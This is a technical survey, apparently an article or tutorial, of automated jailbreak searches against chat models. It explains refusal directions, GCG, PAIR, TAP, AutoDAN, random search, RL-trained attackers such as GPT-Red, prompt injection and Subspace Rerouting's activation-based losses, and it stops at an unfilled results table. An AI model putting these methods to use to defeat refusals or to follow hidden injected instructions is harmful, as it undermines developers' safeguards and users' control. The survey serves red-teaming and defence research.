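# Searching for adversarial inputs with a model's internal representations and with black-box methods

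## Three ways to search for an adversarial input

An adversarial input is text written or optimised to make a language model do what its developers trained it not to do. The idea comes from older kinds of machine learning. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, traces it to spam filters in 2004 and to 2013, when two groups independently used gradients to find inputs that a classifier would get wrong. In the best-known cases, the input is a picture changed too slightly for a person to notice.

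This kind of attack suits images because a pixel can change by a tiny amount, and the gradient (the slope of the model's error with respect to each pixel) gives the direction in which to change it. Text is made of tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, so a token can only be swapped for another one, not changed slightly. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) attribute the failure of earlier automatic searches largely to this limitation in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*.

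Attacks on chat models usually try to stop the model from refusing a request. Developers first train a model to continue text of all kinds, then train it further to follow instructions and decline some of them. *Refusal Before Decoding* (Collu, Conte and colleagues, 2026) names the two main methods for this further training: supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example replies, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the replies that people prefer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) reports that current safety training mostly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens of a reply. If the model gets past those tokens without refusing, little prevents it from completing the reply.

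### Layers, activations and the residual stream

A language model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information from earlier token positions to later ones, and a small network called an MLP then works on each position separately. Both parts add their output to the vector that is already there. Writing $h_i^{(l)}$ for the vector at position $i$ on entry to layer $l$:

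$$\tilde h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(h_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad h_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde h_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde h_i^{(l)}\big)$$

This running sum is the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one position is an activation. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced the view of the model as a stream that every part reads from and writes to.

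Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so what an early layer writes stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the activation at the last token of a prompt can carry information about the whole prompt before the model starts its reply. The chat software adds these last tokens when it wraps each message in a template, which marks the end of the user's turn and the start of the assistant's. Researchers who study refusal usually read activations at these markers.

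### The refusal direction, the probe and the feature

A common hypothesis holds that models represent concepts as directions in the space of activations, so that moving an activation along a direction strengthens the concept. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for such a direction for refusal by the simplest available method. They ran a model on 128 harmful instructions and 128 harmless ones, averaged the activations of each group, and subtracted. With $h(x)$ for the activation that prompt $x$ produces at a fixed layer and position:

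$$r = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{harmful}}} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{harmless}}} h(x), \qquad \hat r = \frac{r}{\lVert r\rVert}$$

Each combination of layer and template position gives a different candidate vector. Arditi and colleagues kept the one that best removed refusal when erased and best caused refusal when added, while otherwise changing the model as little as possible. They erased it by subtracting each activation's component along $\hat r$, replacing $h$ with $h - (\hat r \cdot h)\,\hat r$.

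They did this for 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters. Erasing the direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous. The result matters to attackers because these interventions suggest that the direction helps cause refusal, rather than only correlating with it as many directions do.

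The meaning of the direction is less certain. Arditi and colleagues allow that it might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal. Researchers also haven't settled which two groups of prompts to contrast. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) applies the same formula to two newer 8-billion-parameter models, but contrasts prompts the model refused with prompts it did not refuse. This differs from contrasting harmful and harmless prompts wherever a model refuses something harmless. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes a separate direction for each set of prompts and does not accept that one direction fully explains refusal. A direction can still be a useful guide for a search even if it isn't the complete mechanism.

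The same recipe can be used for behaviours other than refusal. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (Akar, 2026) built a direction for "answer in German" from pairs of German and English texts. Such a direction is called a steering vector when someone adds it to the model's activations during a run to push its behaviour one way.

A linear probe gets at the same information by training a classifier. Given activations with labels (this prompt led to a refusal, that one did not), the training fits a weight vector $w$ and an offset $b$ so that

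$$p(\text{refusal} \mid x) = \sigma\big(w \cdot h(x) + b\big)$$

where $\sigma$ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The language model's own weights stay fixed throughout. Collu and colleagues are careful about what a good probe proves: the information is there to be read at that layer, but the model may not be using it.

Winninger, Addad and Kapusta (2025), in *Using Mechanistic Interpretability to Craft Adversarial Attacks against Large Language Models*, found that in their small models the probe's $w$ was close to the refusal direction and its $b$ was close to zero. In those models, following the probe pushes the activation in much the same way as following the refusal direction.

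Sparse autoencoders start without labels. A model has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions, so each number in an activation takes part in many concepts at once. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that tries to undo the mixing. Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, write its two halves as

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

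Here $\sigma$ is a function that sets most entries to zero. The encoder turns an activation $h$ of $d$ numbers into a much longer list $z$, which has about 65,000 entries in the smallest SAE that Assogba and colleagues use, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from $z$. The SAE is trained to rebuild the activation accurately from few non-zero entries. Each entry of $z$ is one SAE feature, ideally matching one concept, and each feature has its own direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. Because the training uses no labels, someone must find out afterwards what a feature responds to, and many features are hard to describe neatly.

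### What the searcher gets to read

Searches for adversarial inputs differ in many ways, but the difference that matters most here is the signal that ranks one candidate above another.

Black-box search uses only what the model returns to a user, usually its text. The searcher sends a prompt, reads the reply, changes the prompt and tries again, often using a second language model to rewrite the prompt. In NIST's definition, a black-box attacker can query the model but knows little or nothing else about it. The queries may return confidence scores, which an ordinary chat window doesn't show.

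In output-guided white-box search, the searcher chooses a reply in advance and looks for a prompt that makes it more likely. The searcher needs the probabilities that the model assigns to particular tokens, or the gradients of those probabilities, but doesn't need to interpret any activations. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) is the standard example. Collu and colleagues describe AutoDAN, a genetic search, as black-box, but it belongs here too because it scores prompts by the log-probability of a chosen reply.

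Representation-guided search scores a candidate by the activations it produces. The score can be how far the activations lie along the refusal direction, a probe's output on them, or how strongly they activate an SAE feature. The searcher needs the model's weights and a direction, probe or feature found beforehand. A probe at layer 10 of a 30-layer model can score a candidate after running only the first ten layers, without generating a reply.

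("White-box" is a loose word in this literature. NIST reserves it for attackers who know everything, training data included, and would class someone who has the weights but not the data as grey-box. Most papers call anyone with the weights a white-box attacker.)

Some evidence supports using activations to guide the search. Arditi and colleagues tested a model with 1.8 billion parameters using one adversarial suffix, a string that gets past refusal when appended to a request. Harmful requests alone produced activations well aligned with the refusal direction. Adding a random suffix of the same length changed little, but adding the adversarial suffix reduced the alignment to about the level of harmless requests. The attention heads that normally write to the refusal direction also shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. The experiment covered only one suffix and one small model,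 but if suffixes work by reducing alignment with the refusal direction, a search could try to reduce it directly.

### A toy example

Suppose a developer has trained a chat model to refuse recipes for lemon cake, and suppose its activations have two numbers rather than thousands. The refusal direction is $\hat r = (0.6,\ 0.8)$, which has length 1. A plain request for the recipe produces the activation $(3, 4)$, and its score is the projection onto the direction:

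$$0.6 \times 3 + 0.8 \times 4 = 5$$

The searcher tries two small edits to the wording.

| Prompt | Activation | Score | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (3, 4) | 5.0 | refusal |
| Edit A | (2, 1) | 2.0 | refusal |
| Edit B | (4, 3) | 4.8 | refusal |

If all three refusals are worded the same, someone who sees only the replies has no reason to build on edit A rather than edit B and has to guess what to try next. Someone who reads activations can see that edit A covered more than half the distance to zero and edit B almost none, so they keep A and continue editing from there.

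Some papers instead use the cosine, which divides the projection by the activation's length so that a prompt cannot score well just by producing a small activation. The ranking is the same here (about 0.89 for A and 0.96 for B, compared with 1 for the original), but the gap is much narrower.

The example makes the method look more reliable than it is, because a low score doesn't guarantee success. An edit that changed "lemon cake" to "lemon tea" would also lower the score, but the model would then give a reply that nobody wanted. A searcher still has to generate replies occasionally and check them.

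It also leaves out the third searcher, who can read the model's token probabilities. Both edits end in refusal, but the probability that the model would have opened with "Sure" might be one in fifty after edit A and one in a thousand after edit B. This searcher therefore has a graded signal too, without knowing anything about refusal directions, and GCG uses that signal.

### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

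GCG appends a suffix to a request and adjusts the suffix until the model is likely to begin its reply with a chosen target string. For the forbidden cake, the target might be "Sure, here is a recipe for lemon cake". Zou and colleagues targeted only the opening because specifying a complete answer would single out one wording among many acceptable ones and tie the suffix to one request. The word "Sure" alone would be too loose a target, because a suffix that told the model to forget the request and tell a joke could also produce it. An opening that repeats the request keeps the reply on topic without fixing the rest of its wording. The method relies on the model continuing to comply once it has begun, which shallow safety training makes likely.

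The loss is the negative log-probability of the target. If the prompt with its suffix is $x_{1:n}$ and the target is the $H$ tokens $x^\star_{n+1:n+H}$, then

$$\mathcal L(x_{1:n}) = -\log p\big(x^\star_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n}\big) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H} \log p\big(x^\star_{n+i} \mid x_{1:n},\, x^\star_{n+1:n+i-1}\big)$$

If the model gives the three tokens of a target probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8, their product is 0.04 and the loss is 3.22. A change to the suffix that doubles the first probability lowers the loss to 2.53. The model may well refuse in both cases, but the search has made measurable progress.

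The search itself goes round a loop:

1. Compute the loss for the current suffix, and its gradient with respect to the choice of token at each suffix position. For each position this yields one number per vocabulary entry, an estimate of how the loss would change if that entry stood there.
2. At each position, shortlist the tokens with the most promising estimates.
3. Draw a random batch of candidate suffixes from the shortlists, each differing from the current suffix in a single token.
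4. Run the model on every candidate and compute its true loss.
5. Keep the candidate with the lowest loss, and start again.

The gradient estimates the effect of a tiny change, but swapping one token for another is a large change, so the estimate is often wrong. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) points out that GCG uses the gradient only to list candidate swaps, then chooses among them by their exact loss. Testing every possible swap would avoid the estimate, but with a suffix of ten tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, each step would require half a million runs of the model.

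Like GCG, the earlier method AutoPrompt uses gradients to propose swaps and then tests them exactly, but it chooses one position before each step, whereas GCG draws candidates from all positions. This difference had a large effect. When Zou and colleagues used each method to try to make Llama-2-7B-Chat output exact strings, GCG succeeded for 57% of the strings and AutoPrompt for 3%.

A universal suffix is one string that works when appended to many different requests. GCG finds one by searching for a suffix that lowers the total loss over several requests, adding each new request only once the suffix works on the earlier ones. Zou and colleagues optimised such a suffix on 25 requests for Llama-2-7B-Chat. It succeeded on 88% of those requests and on 84% of 100 others not used in the search.

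GCG has been the usual baseline ever since, including for representation-guided methods. Winninger and colleagues compare their method with it, as do Akar and *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (Cakar, Guan and Kehe, 2026). Winninger and colleagues object that GCG optimises end to end without regard to what happens in between. Cakar and colleagues similarly object that it targets the output, which they see as a symptom, rather than the mechanism of refusal.

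GCG needs the weights too, because it computes gradients through the entire model at every step, which nobody can do through a chat window. When a representation-guided search beats GCG, the result helps show whether someone who has the weights should guide the search by the model's activations or by its output. It doesn't show whether either method would beat black-box search, in which a person or another language model repeatedly rewrites prompts and reads the replies. Papers that report beating GCG can easily leave readers believing that the new method beats black-box search as well.

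GCG is also a weaker baseline than it used to be. In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran it on three open models and used GPT-4o to judge the replies. It succeeded on 62.6% of requests for a model with half a billion parameters, 39.9% for one with a billion, and 4.0% for one with 20 billion. They kept the runs short to save computation, and the models differ in more than size, so 4.0% is not an upper limit for models of that size. But a method can beat GCG on a larger or newer model and still fail on most requests.

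### Yardsticks

The headline number in nearly all of this work is the attack success rate, the share of test requests for which the attack is judged to have worked. *HarmBench* (2024), a widely used benchmark, gives it as

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f(x_i),\, y\big)$$

where $f(x_i)$ is the model's reply to the attack prompt $x_i$, $y$ is the behaviour that the attacker wants, and $c$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Everything depends on $c$.

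The method that takes the least compute is a phrase check, which counts a reply as a success if it contains none of a list of stock refusal phrases. The list in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), which follows the practice of Zou and colleagues, includes "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", but also "illegal", "OpenAI" and "Hello!". A reply that says "Hello!" and then gives the cake recipe is therefore counted as a refusal. Counting a failed attack as a success is a more common mistake, because gibberish contains none of the phrases. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that translates requests into rarely spoken languages, and measured a success rate of 96.0% with a phrase check and 2.7% with a stricter judge. Many of the replies had only translated the request back into English.

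A classifier judge is a model that decides whether the reply delivers what the request asked for. This is much closer to what people want to know, but judges use different criteria. The HarmBench classifier checks whether a reply is a clear instance of the requested behaviour, while Llama Guard 3 checks whether the text is unsafe. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) applied eight evaluators, including these two, to the same 1,040 replies to GCG attacks on two Llama models and found success rates from 1.9% to 7.7%. For a judge that scores replies from 1 to 5, counting only the top score as a success, instead of 3 and above, lowered the rate from 4.6% to 1.3%.

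One of the paper's authors judged the outputs by hand and found that GCG succeeded 4.2% of the time on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Zou and colleagues had reported 84% for their universal suffix on the same model. The runs and the standards for success both differed, so the gap has no single explanation, but it is a good reason not to reuse one paper's GCG figure in another.

The reported success rate also depends on the number of attempts. Many studies count a request as broken if any of $K$ attempts succeeds. If each attempt independently works with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^K$. Nguyen and colleagues give an example with $p = 0.01$, where making 90 attempts raises the rate from 1% to about 60%, even though the attack is no better.

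There is no standard unit for how much work a search takes. Black-box studies count queries, meaning messages sent to the model. White-box studies count forward passes (runs of the model on an input) or report time. Cakar and colleagues, for example, report that GCG took 81 minutes and their own faster variant took two and a half on the same hardware. These figures are hard to convert into one another because a forward pass that stops at an early layer takes less computation than a full one, a gradient takes extra computation, and a black-box search may spend most of its computation on the second model that rewrites the prompts. Providers can also notice queries sent to their models, a risk that doesn't arise with forward passes on one's own machine.

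Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of $n$ tokens it is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1})\Big)$$

If the model gives every token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. Garbled text scores higher than ordinary prose, often by a factor of hundreds, so a defender can screen for it without knowing anything about the attack. GCG's loss penalises an improbable reply but not an improbable suffix, so its suffixes tend to be garbled.

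An adversarial input transfers when it works on a model other than the surrogate, the model on which the attacker optimised it. Transfer can make white-box search a threat to a model whose weights are secret, because the attacker can run the search on an open model and send the result to the closed one. It also allows a fair comparison with black-box search, since both methods then have the same access to the same target. Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes on open models and tried them on commercial ones. When they counted a request as broken if any of several suffixes worked, they broke 86.6% of requests on GPT-3.5 and 2.1% on Claude 2. They suspected that part of the difference arose because Vicuna, one of the open models they used as surrogates, had been trained on ChatGPT's outputs.

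## Searching with only the model's replies

In most black-box searches, a second language model writes each new prompt after reading the target model's reply to the previous one.

### An attacker model that rewrites the prompt

Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, introduced the best-known method, PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement). It involves a target, an attacker model that writes prompts, and a judge that scores the replies. Each round has four steps:

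1. The attacker model, which knows the goal, writes a prompt.
2. The target replies.
3. The judge reads the prompt and the reply and decides whether the attack has worked.
4. If it hasn't, the attacker model receives the prompt, the reply and the score, and writes a new prompt.

The search is therefore trying to

$$\text{find } P \quad\text{such that}\quad \mathrm{JUDGE}(P, R) = 1, \qquad R \sim q_T(P)$$

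where $R$ is a reply sampled from the target $T$. This objective depends only on text, so an ordinary chat window is enough.

A verdict of 0 or 1 would give the attacker model little guidance by itself, because most attempts score 0. The wording of the reply is more informative. Suppose the target refuses to give recipes for lemon cake, and the attacker model prompts it for a story about a baker. The target writes the story but leaves out the quantities. The judge returns 0, as it would for a flat refusal, but the attacker model can use the reply to write a new prompt requesting the missing quantities.

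Chao and colleagues ran many short conversations in parallel rather than a few long ones, with at most 90 queries per request. They found this effective, which suggests that starting new conversations helps, as well as refining prompts within them. In tests on models of that period, PAIR got GPT-4 to comply with 48% of requests and Claude 2 with none.

*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) extends the same loop into a tree search called TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning). In each round, the attacker model writes several variations of each surviving prompt, and an evaluator model discards the unpromising ones before they reach the target. The target answers the rest, and the evaluator keeps the prompts with the best-scoring replies for the next round. TAP needs no more feedback from the target than PAIR does.

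Mehrotra and colleagues also tested the method with each addition removed in turn. With GPT-4 Turbo as the target, the full method succeeded on 84% of requests. The success rate fell to 48% when the attacker model wrote only one variation per round. Without pruning, the success rate stayed within 12% of the full method's, but the search needed nearly twice as many queries. Pruning saves queries partly by shifting work to the evaluator, so total computation falls by less than the number of queries.

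### Genetic and random search

Two other methods often appear under the heading "black-box" although they need more than text. One is AutoDAN, which Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *AutoDAN*, built as a genetic algorithm. It starts from a handwritten jailbreak (a prompt that gets past a model's refusal), which a language model rewrites into a population of variants. The fitness of a variant $J$ is GCG's loss with the sign reversed:

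$$S(J) = \log p(\text{target string} \mid J,\ \text{request})$$

The fittest variants go into the next generation unchanged. The algorithm draws parents for the remaining places with probability

$$P(J_i) = \frac{e^{S(J_i)}}{\sum_j e^{S(J_j)}}$$

Since $e^{S(J)}$ is the probability of the target string, a variant that makes the string three times as likely is three times as likely to become a parent. Parents exchange sentences, and a language model rewrites some of their offspring. Another step replaces single words with near-synonyms that have appeared in high-scoring prompts. The score doesn't measure fluency, but the resulting prompts read as prose because people or language models wrote all the material.

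Random search is simpler, since it needs no gradient and no second model. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, append a suffix to the request and change a few neighbouring tokens at a random position. They keep the change if it raises the probability that the reply opens with a word such as "Sure". The search needs only that probability from each query. It often goes faster when it starts from a suffix that worked on an easier request.

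Andriushchenko and colleagues reported success on all 50 test requests for every model in their main comparison, which included GPT-4o. Those models are now old, and the handwritten template around the suffix contributed to the result. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the template succeeded on every request without any search. Random search also produces suffixes as garbled as GCG's, whereas the other methods produce readable text.

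Random search works on a closed model only if the provider returns token probabilities. Anthropic's service did not return them, so Andriushchenko and colleagues had to attack the Claude models in other ways. They also mention two earlier attacks that relied on a setting in OpenAI's service and stopped working when OpenAI changed it.

Labels for these methods vary between papers. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) classes PAIR as black-box, random search as grey-box and AutoDAN as white-box. Random search is best grouped with AutoDAN under output-guided search, although neither needs the gradients that GCG uses.

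### Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

In PAIR and TAP, the attacker model's weights never change, so it can't apply what worked on one request to the next. With reinforcement learning, the attacker model writes a prompt, receives a reward based on the target's response, and updates its weights to make successful prompts more likely. Most of the computation then happens during training rather than during each attack.

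The attacker model's reward can come from text alone. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), a judge model adapted to each goal supplies the reward, and the tests include goals that were absent from the attacker's training. The attacker had ordinary safety training but still became effective.

The largest published example is OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), which trained an attacker with about as much computation as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on a recent production model. The attacker's main task is prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a web page, email or file so that an AI agent follows them instead of its user's. The attacker trains alongside several defender models. It earns a reward for a valid attack, and the defenders earn one for resisting the attack and finishing their original task.

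In early runs with one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Adding defenders with different strengths pushed it toward attacks that targeted each one's weakness. For attacks on refusal, the reward measures how close the reply comes to the worst possible answer, and a filter rejects prompts that don't look like plausible user conversations. The filter makes readability part of the training, whereas in PAIR it is a by-product of using a language model.

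GPT-Red can query the defender while it works on an attack. It receives the defender's response, verdicts from judge models, and often the log-likelihoods of the defender's tokens, so it too is only loosely black-box.

Wallace and colleagues tested how much this feedback helps, using an attacker with fixed weights. Given the results of its earlier attempts, the attacker succeeded more often than with the same number of independent attempts, and the advantage grew with the number of queries. The tasks involved overriding a developer's instructions rather than getting past a refusal, but the result supports refinement more strongly than PAIR's many short conversations do.

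### What the searches cost

PAIR, TAP and trained attackers produce readable prompts because a language model writes the whole text, so a filter for garbled text catches few of them. The prompts are also longer than the suffix GCG adds, and AutoDAN's run to whole paragraphs.

Chao and colleagues report that PAIR needed 10 queries per success on Vicuna, an early open chat model, while GCG needed about 256,000. The gap in computation is smaller, because a GCG query only requires the model to compute a loss, while a PAIR query requires it to generate a full reply.

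PAIR looks less efficient when measured by tokens. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), which reimplements published attacks in one framework, finds that PAIR reaches a high success rate but uses far more tokens per query than several attacks that do nearly as well. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) cuts PAIR's maximum from 90 queries to 15 in tests on the strongest commercial models, because the usual budget would be prohibitively expensive. In a separate test on Qwen2.5-7B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the paper stops PAIR once it has used as many tokens as a rival attack, and PAIR's success rate falls substantially.

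*Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) applies a similar test to AutoDAN. It compares ways of using the same amount of computation, and finds that sampling more replies elicits harmful answers more efficiently than AutoDAN's optimisation does. On two of the models, AutoDAN's success rate was already very high before the optimisation began. Its handwritten starting material seems to account for much of its success there, as the template does in random search.

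### Comparisons under one limit on fluency

Comparing a garbled suffix with a readable prompt is difficult because a simple filter would stop only one of them. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, addressed this by making every attack pass the same filter. They counted how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs in a trillion tokens of web pages, books, code and other text. If $C$ is the count, the probability of a token given the one before it, and the perplexity of a window of eight tokens, are

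$$P(w_n \mid w_{n-1}) = \frac{C(w_{n-1}, w_n)}{C(w_{n-1})}, \qquad \mathrm{PPL}_2 = \Big(\prod_{n=2}^{8}\frac{1}{P(w_n \mid w_{n-1})}\Big)^{1/7}$$

They added one to each count so that pairs missing from the data don't get a probability of zero. The filter rejects a prompt if any window exceeds 38,276, a limit that 99.9% of natural text stays within.

The filter stopped all of the original random-search prompts and nearly all of GCG's. Boreiko and colleagues then adapted each attack so that its search discards candidates that would fail the filter. They ran the attacks on 300 HarmBench requests against ten open models with up to 13 billion parameters, and used the HarmBench classifier to judge the replies. BEAST, another of the attacks, builds a suffix from tokens to which the target model assigns high probability.

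| Attack | What guides the search | Success without the filter | Success when adapted to the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | Probability of a chosen reply | 89% | 82% |
| GCG | The same, with gradients | 28% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | Probability of a chosen reply | 22% | 19% |
| PAIR | The text of replies | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | Probability of a chosen reply | 10% | 10% |

The filter did not lower PAIR's success rate, which was already low. The two attacks that normally produce gibberish still succeeded more often, even without their least natural token pairs. Random search was also the most efficient in total computation, including that used by any attacker model or judge. However, each attack kept its own stopping rule, so they did not all use the same amount of computation.

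In the first two rows, random search, which uses no gradients, did more than three times as well as GCG, but it had a handwritten template while GCG had only a suffix. The comparison therefore doesn't show that gradients are useless. A count of computation also leaves out the work of writing the template, and Boreiko and colleagues acknowledge that ready-made material hides part of what an attack really requires.

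Prompts that pass the same filter can also differ in readability. The adapted random-search suffixes are still incoherent. On Llama-2-7B, their median perplexity under the model itself fell from about 784,000 to 56,000, still far above that of ordinary prose. When Boreiko and colleagues tightened the limit so that only 95% of natural text passed, random search had trouble exceeding a 25% success rate on a subset of 50 requests, compared with 62% under the looser limit. The tighter limit would also turn away more ordinary users.

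PAIR's low score has a possible explanation in the choice of attacker model, Mixtral-8x7B, which was already modest by the standards of 2024.

### Stronger attackers and newer targets

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, measured how much the attacker model matters. They ran PAIR, TAP and two other attacks of this kind on more than 600 pairs of attacker and target, and used a general knowledge and reasoning test to measure each model's capability. For each target they fitted a straight line to the log-odds of success:

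$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = k\,\delta + b$$

Here $p$ is the success rate and $\delta$ is the attacker's capability minus the target's. Increasing $\delta$ by a fixed amount therefore always multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. If decreasing $\delta$ by that amount cut the odds to a third of their previous value, a success rate of 50% would fall to 25% after one decrease and 10% after two.

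Success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. Four early Llama models were harder to break than expected from their capability, so safety training matters too. The choice of judge within the loop made no difference when one success in many attempts was enough. The attacker's ability to find persuasive wording seems to matter more than precise feedback.

This requirement limits who can run such a search against the newest models. Another obstacle is that models with safety training often refuse to help attack another model. Panfilov and colleagues avoided this by training open models further until they stopped refusing. A search may therefore require access to the attacker model's weights even when it doesn't need the target's.

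Text-only search can overtake GCG when it uses a stronger attacker model. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) compared GCG with TAP on 80 pairs of tasks, each combining a user's request with a hidden instruction. An attack counted as successful if the agent carried out the hidden instruction, for example by sending an email, so a lenient judge could not inflate the results. Against Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters, TAP succeeded 45.2% of the time and GCG 24.1%.

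Hofer and colleagues attribute the gap to GCG's unstable optimisation under reasonable compute budgets. However, TAP used GPT-5 as its attacker model, which is far more capable than the target, and GCG had no comparable help. The result is good evidence about which method an attacker with access to GPT-5 should choose, but not about which method works better with the same compute. Against GPT-5, TAP succeeded about 5% of the time, and more often when success on any of four attempts counted.

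Human attackers remain a strong baseline for automated search. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) judged gradient-based attacks still unreliable and recommended working directly in text. On a selected set of tests, their automated search succeeded 69% of the time, and human attackers collectively succeeded 100% of the time. A year later, Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-Red beat human attackers on scenarios from a public prompt-injection competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. They caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red does not try.

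GPT-Red succeeded less than 4% of the time against GPT-5.6 in the same kind of scenario, even without the extra safeguards of a deployed model. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, so an attacker that uses different methods might do better. The figure is also weak evidence about refusals, because GPT-Red has had less training on getting past them than on prompt injection.

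## Moving a prompt's activations out of the refusal region

*Exploring the use of mechanistic interpretability to craft adversarial attacks*, a 2024 course project by Winninger, was an early attempt at representation-guided search. It adapted GCG to move prompts out of the region of activation space linked to refusal, but leaving that region was not enough to produce a working adversarial string. In March 2025, Winninger and colleagues published Subspace Rerouting (SSR), a method that did work, at least on small models.

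### One loss, three kinds of target

SSR adds a suffix to the request and improves it with a token search adapted from GCG's. The main change is in the loss. The searcher chooses some layers and, for each one, a target region $E_k$ of activations that the model tends to produce for requests it accepts. If $h_k(s)$ is the activation at the $k$-th chosen layer when the prompt ends in suffix $s$, the loss is

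$$\mathcal L(s) = \sum_k \alpha_k\, d_k\big(h_k(s),\, E_k\big)$$

Here $d_k$ measures how far the activation is from the region, and $\alpha_k$ sets how much that layer counts. The probe and direction versions read the activation at the last token of the prompt. ("Subspace" is a loose name, since most of the regions are simply everything on one side of a boundary.)

This loss does not depend on the model's reply, and layers after the last targeted one cannot affect it because each layer receives input only from earlier layers. The search can therefore stop the forward pass at the last targeted layer and backpropagate from there, whereas GCG has to run every layer and also process the target string.

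The first version of SSR measures distance with linear probes. Winninger and colleagues took 60 harmful instructions and changed a few words in each to make a harmless twin, so that the two groups would differ in harm more than in topic or style. They trained one probe per layer to tell the groups apart. The loss is

$$\mathcal L = -\sum_k \alpha_k \log\big(1 - p_k(h_k)\big)$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of "harmful" according to the probe. (The paper's text defines it as the probability of "harmless", but the search would then make prompts look more harmful.) At one layer with a weight of 1, a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 2.30, and a probability of 0.1 gives 0.11. These probes learn to detect harm, not refusal, so the attack relies on the model using similar information when it decides whether to refuse.

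The second version uses the refusal direction $\hat r_k$ at each chosen layer. It imitates a form of steering that replaces an activation $h$ with $h + a\,(\hat r \cdot h)\,\hat r$. Setting $a=-1$ erases the component along the refusal direction, and $a=-2$ reverses its sign. SSR looks for a suffix with the same effect:

$$\mathcal L = \sum_k \alpha_k \Big( (1+a_k)\,\hat r_k \cdot h_k^{*} \;-\; \hat r_k \cdot h_k \Big)^2$$

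Here $h_k^{*}$ is the activation for the original request. In the lemon cake example, the plain request scored 5, so $a=-2$ sets a target of −5. Edit A scored 2, which is 7 away from the target, so its loss is 49. Edit B scored 4.8, so its loss is about 96. The full loss also has a term that penalises changes to the rest of the activation, but Winninger and colleagues found that this term made little difference.

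The third version targets attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention part of a layer. Arditi and colleagues had seen an adversarial suffix draw some heads' attention away from the request, and SSR tries to cause this deliberately. Let $A_{n,i}$ be the weight that a head at the last position $n$ gives to token $i$, and $v_i$ the vector it reads there. Winninger and colleagues tried two losses for each head:

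$$\mathcal L_1 = -\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{suffix}} A_{n,i}, \qquad \mathcal L_2 = \Big\lVert \sum_i A_{n,i}\, v_i \Big\rVert$$

The first loss rewards attention to the suffix, and the second makes the head's output small. Because the attention weights always sum to one, the search can only do this by finding tokens whose vectors are small or cancel out. The second loss worked slightly better.

This version also needs the most preparation, because the searcher must first find the heads involved in refusal. One way is to record a head's output on harmful prompts, copy it into runs on harmless prompts, and check whether the model becomes more likely to refuse. Targeting a single head did not give a reasonable success rate, so Winninger and colleagues targeted the four highest-scoring heads.

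### Results on four small models

The test requests came from AdvBench, the set of harmful instructions that Zou and colleagues released with GCG. The baseline was nanoGCG, an open-source implementation with several later improvements. The table gives the attack success rates that Winninger and colleagues report.

| Model | Probe | Refusal direction | Attention heads | nanoGCG | No suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
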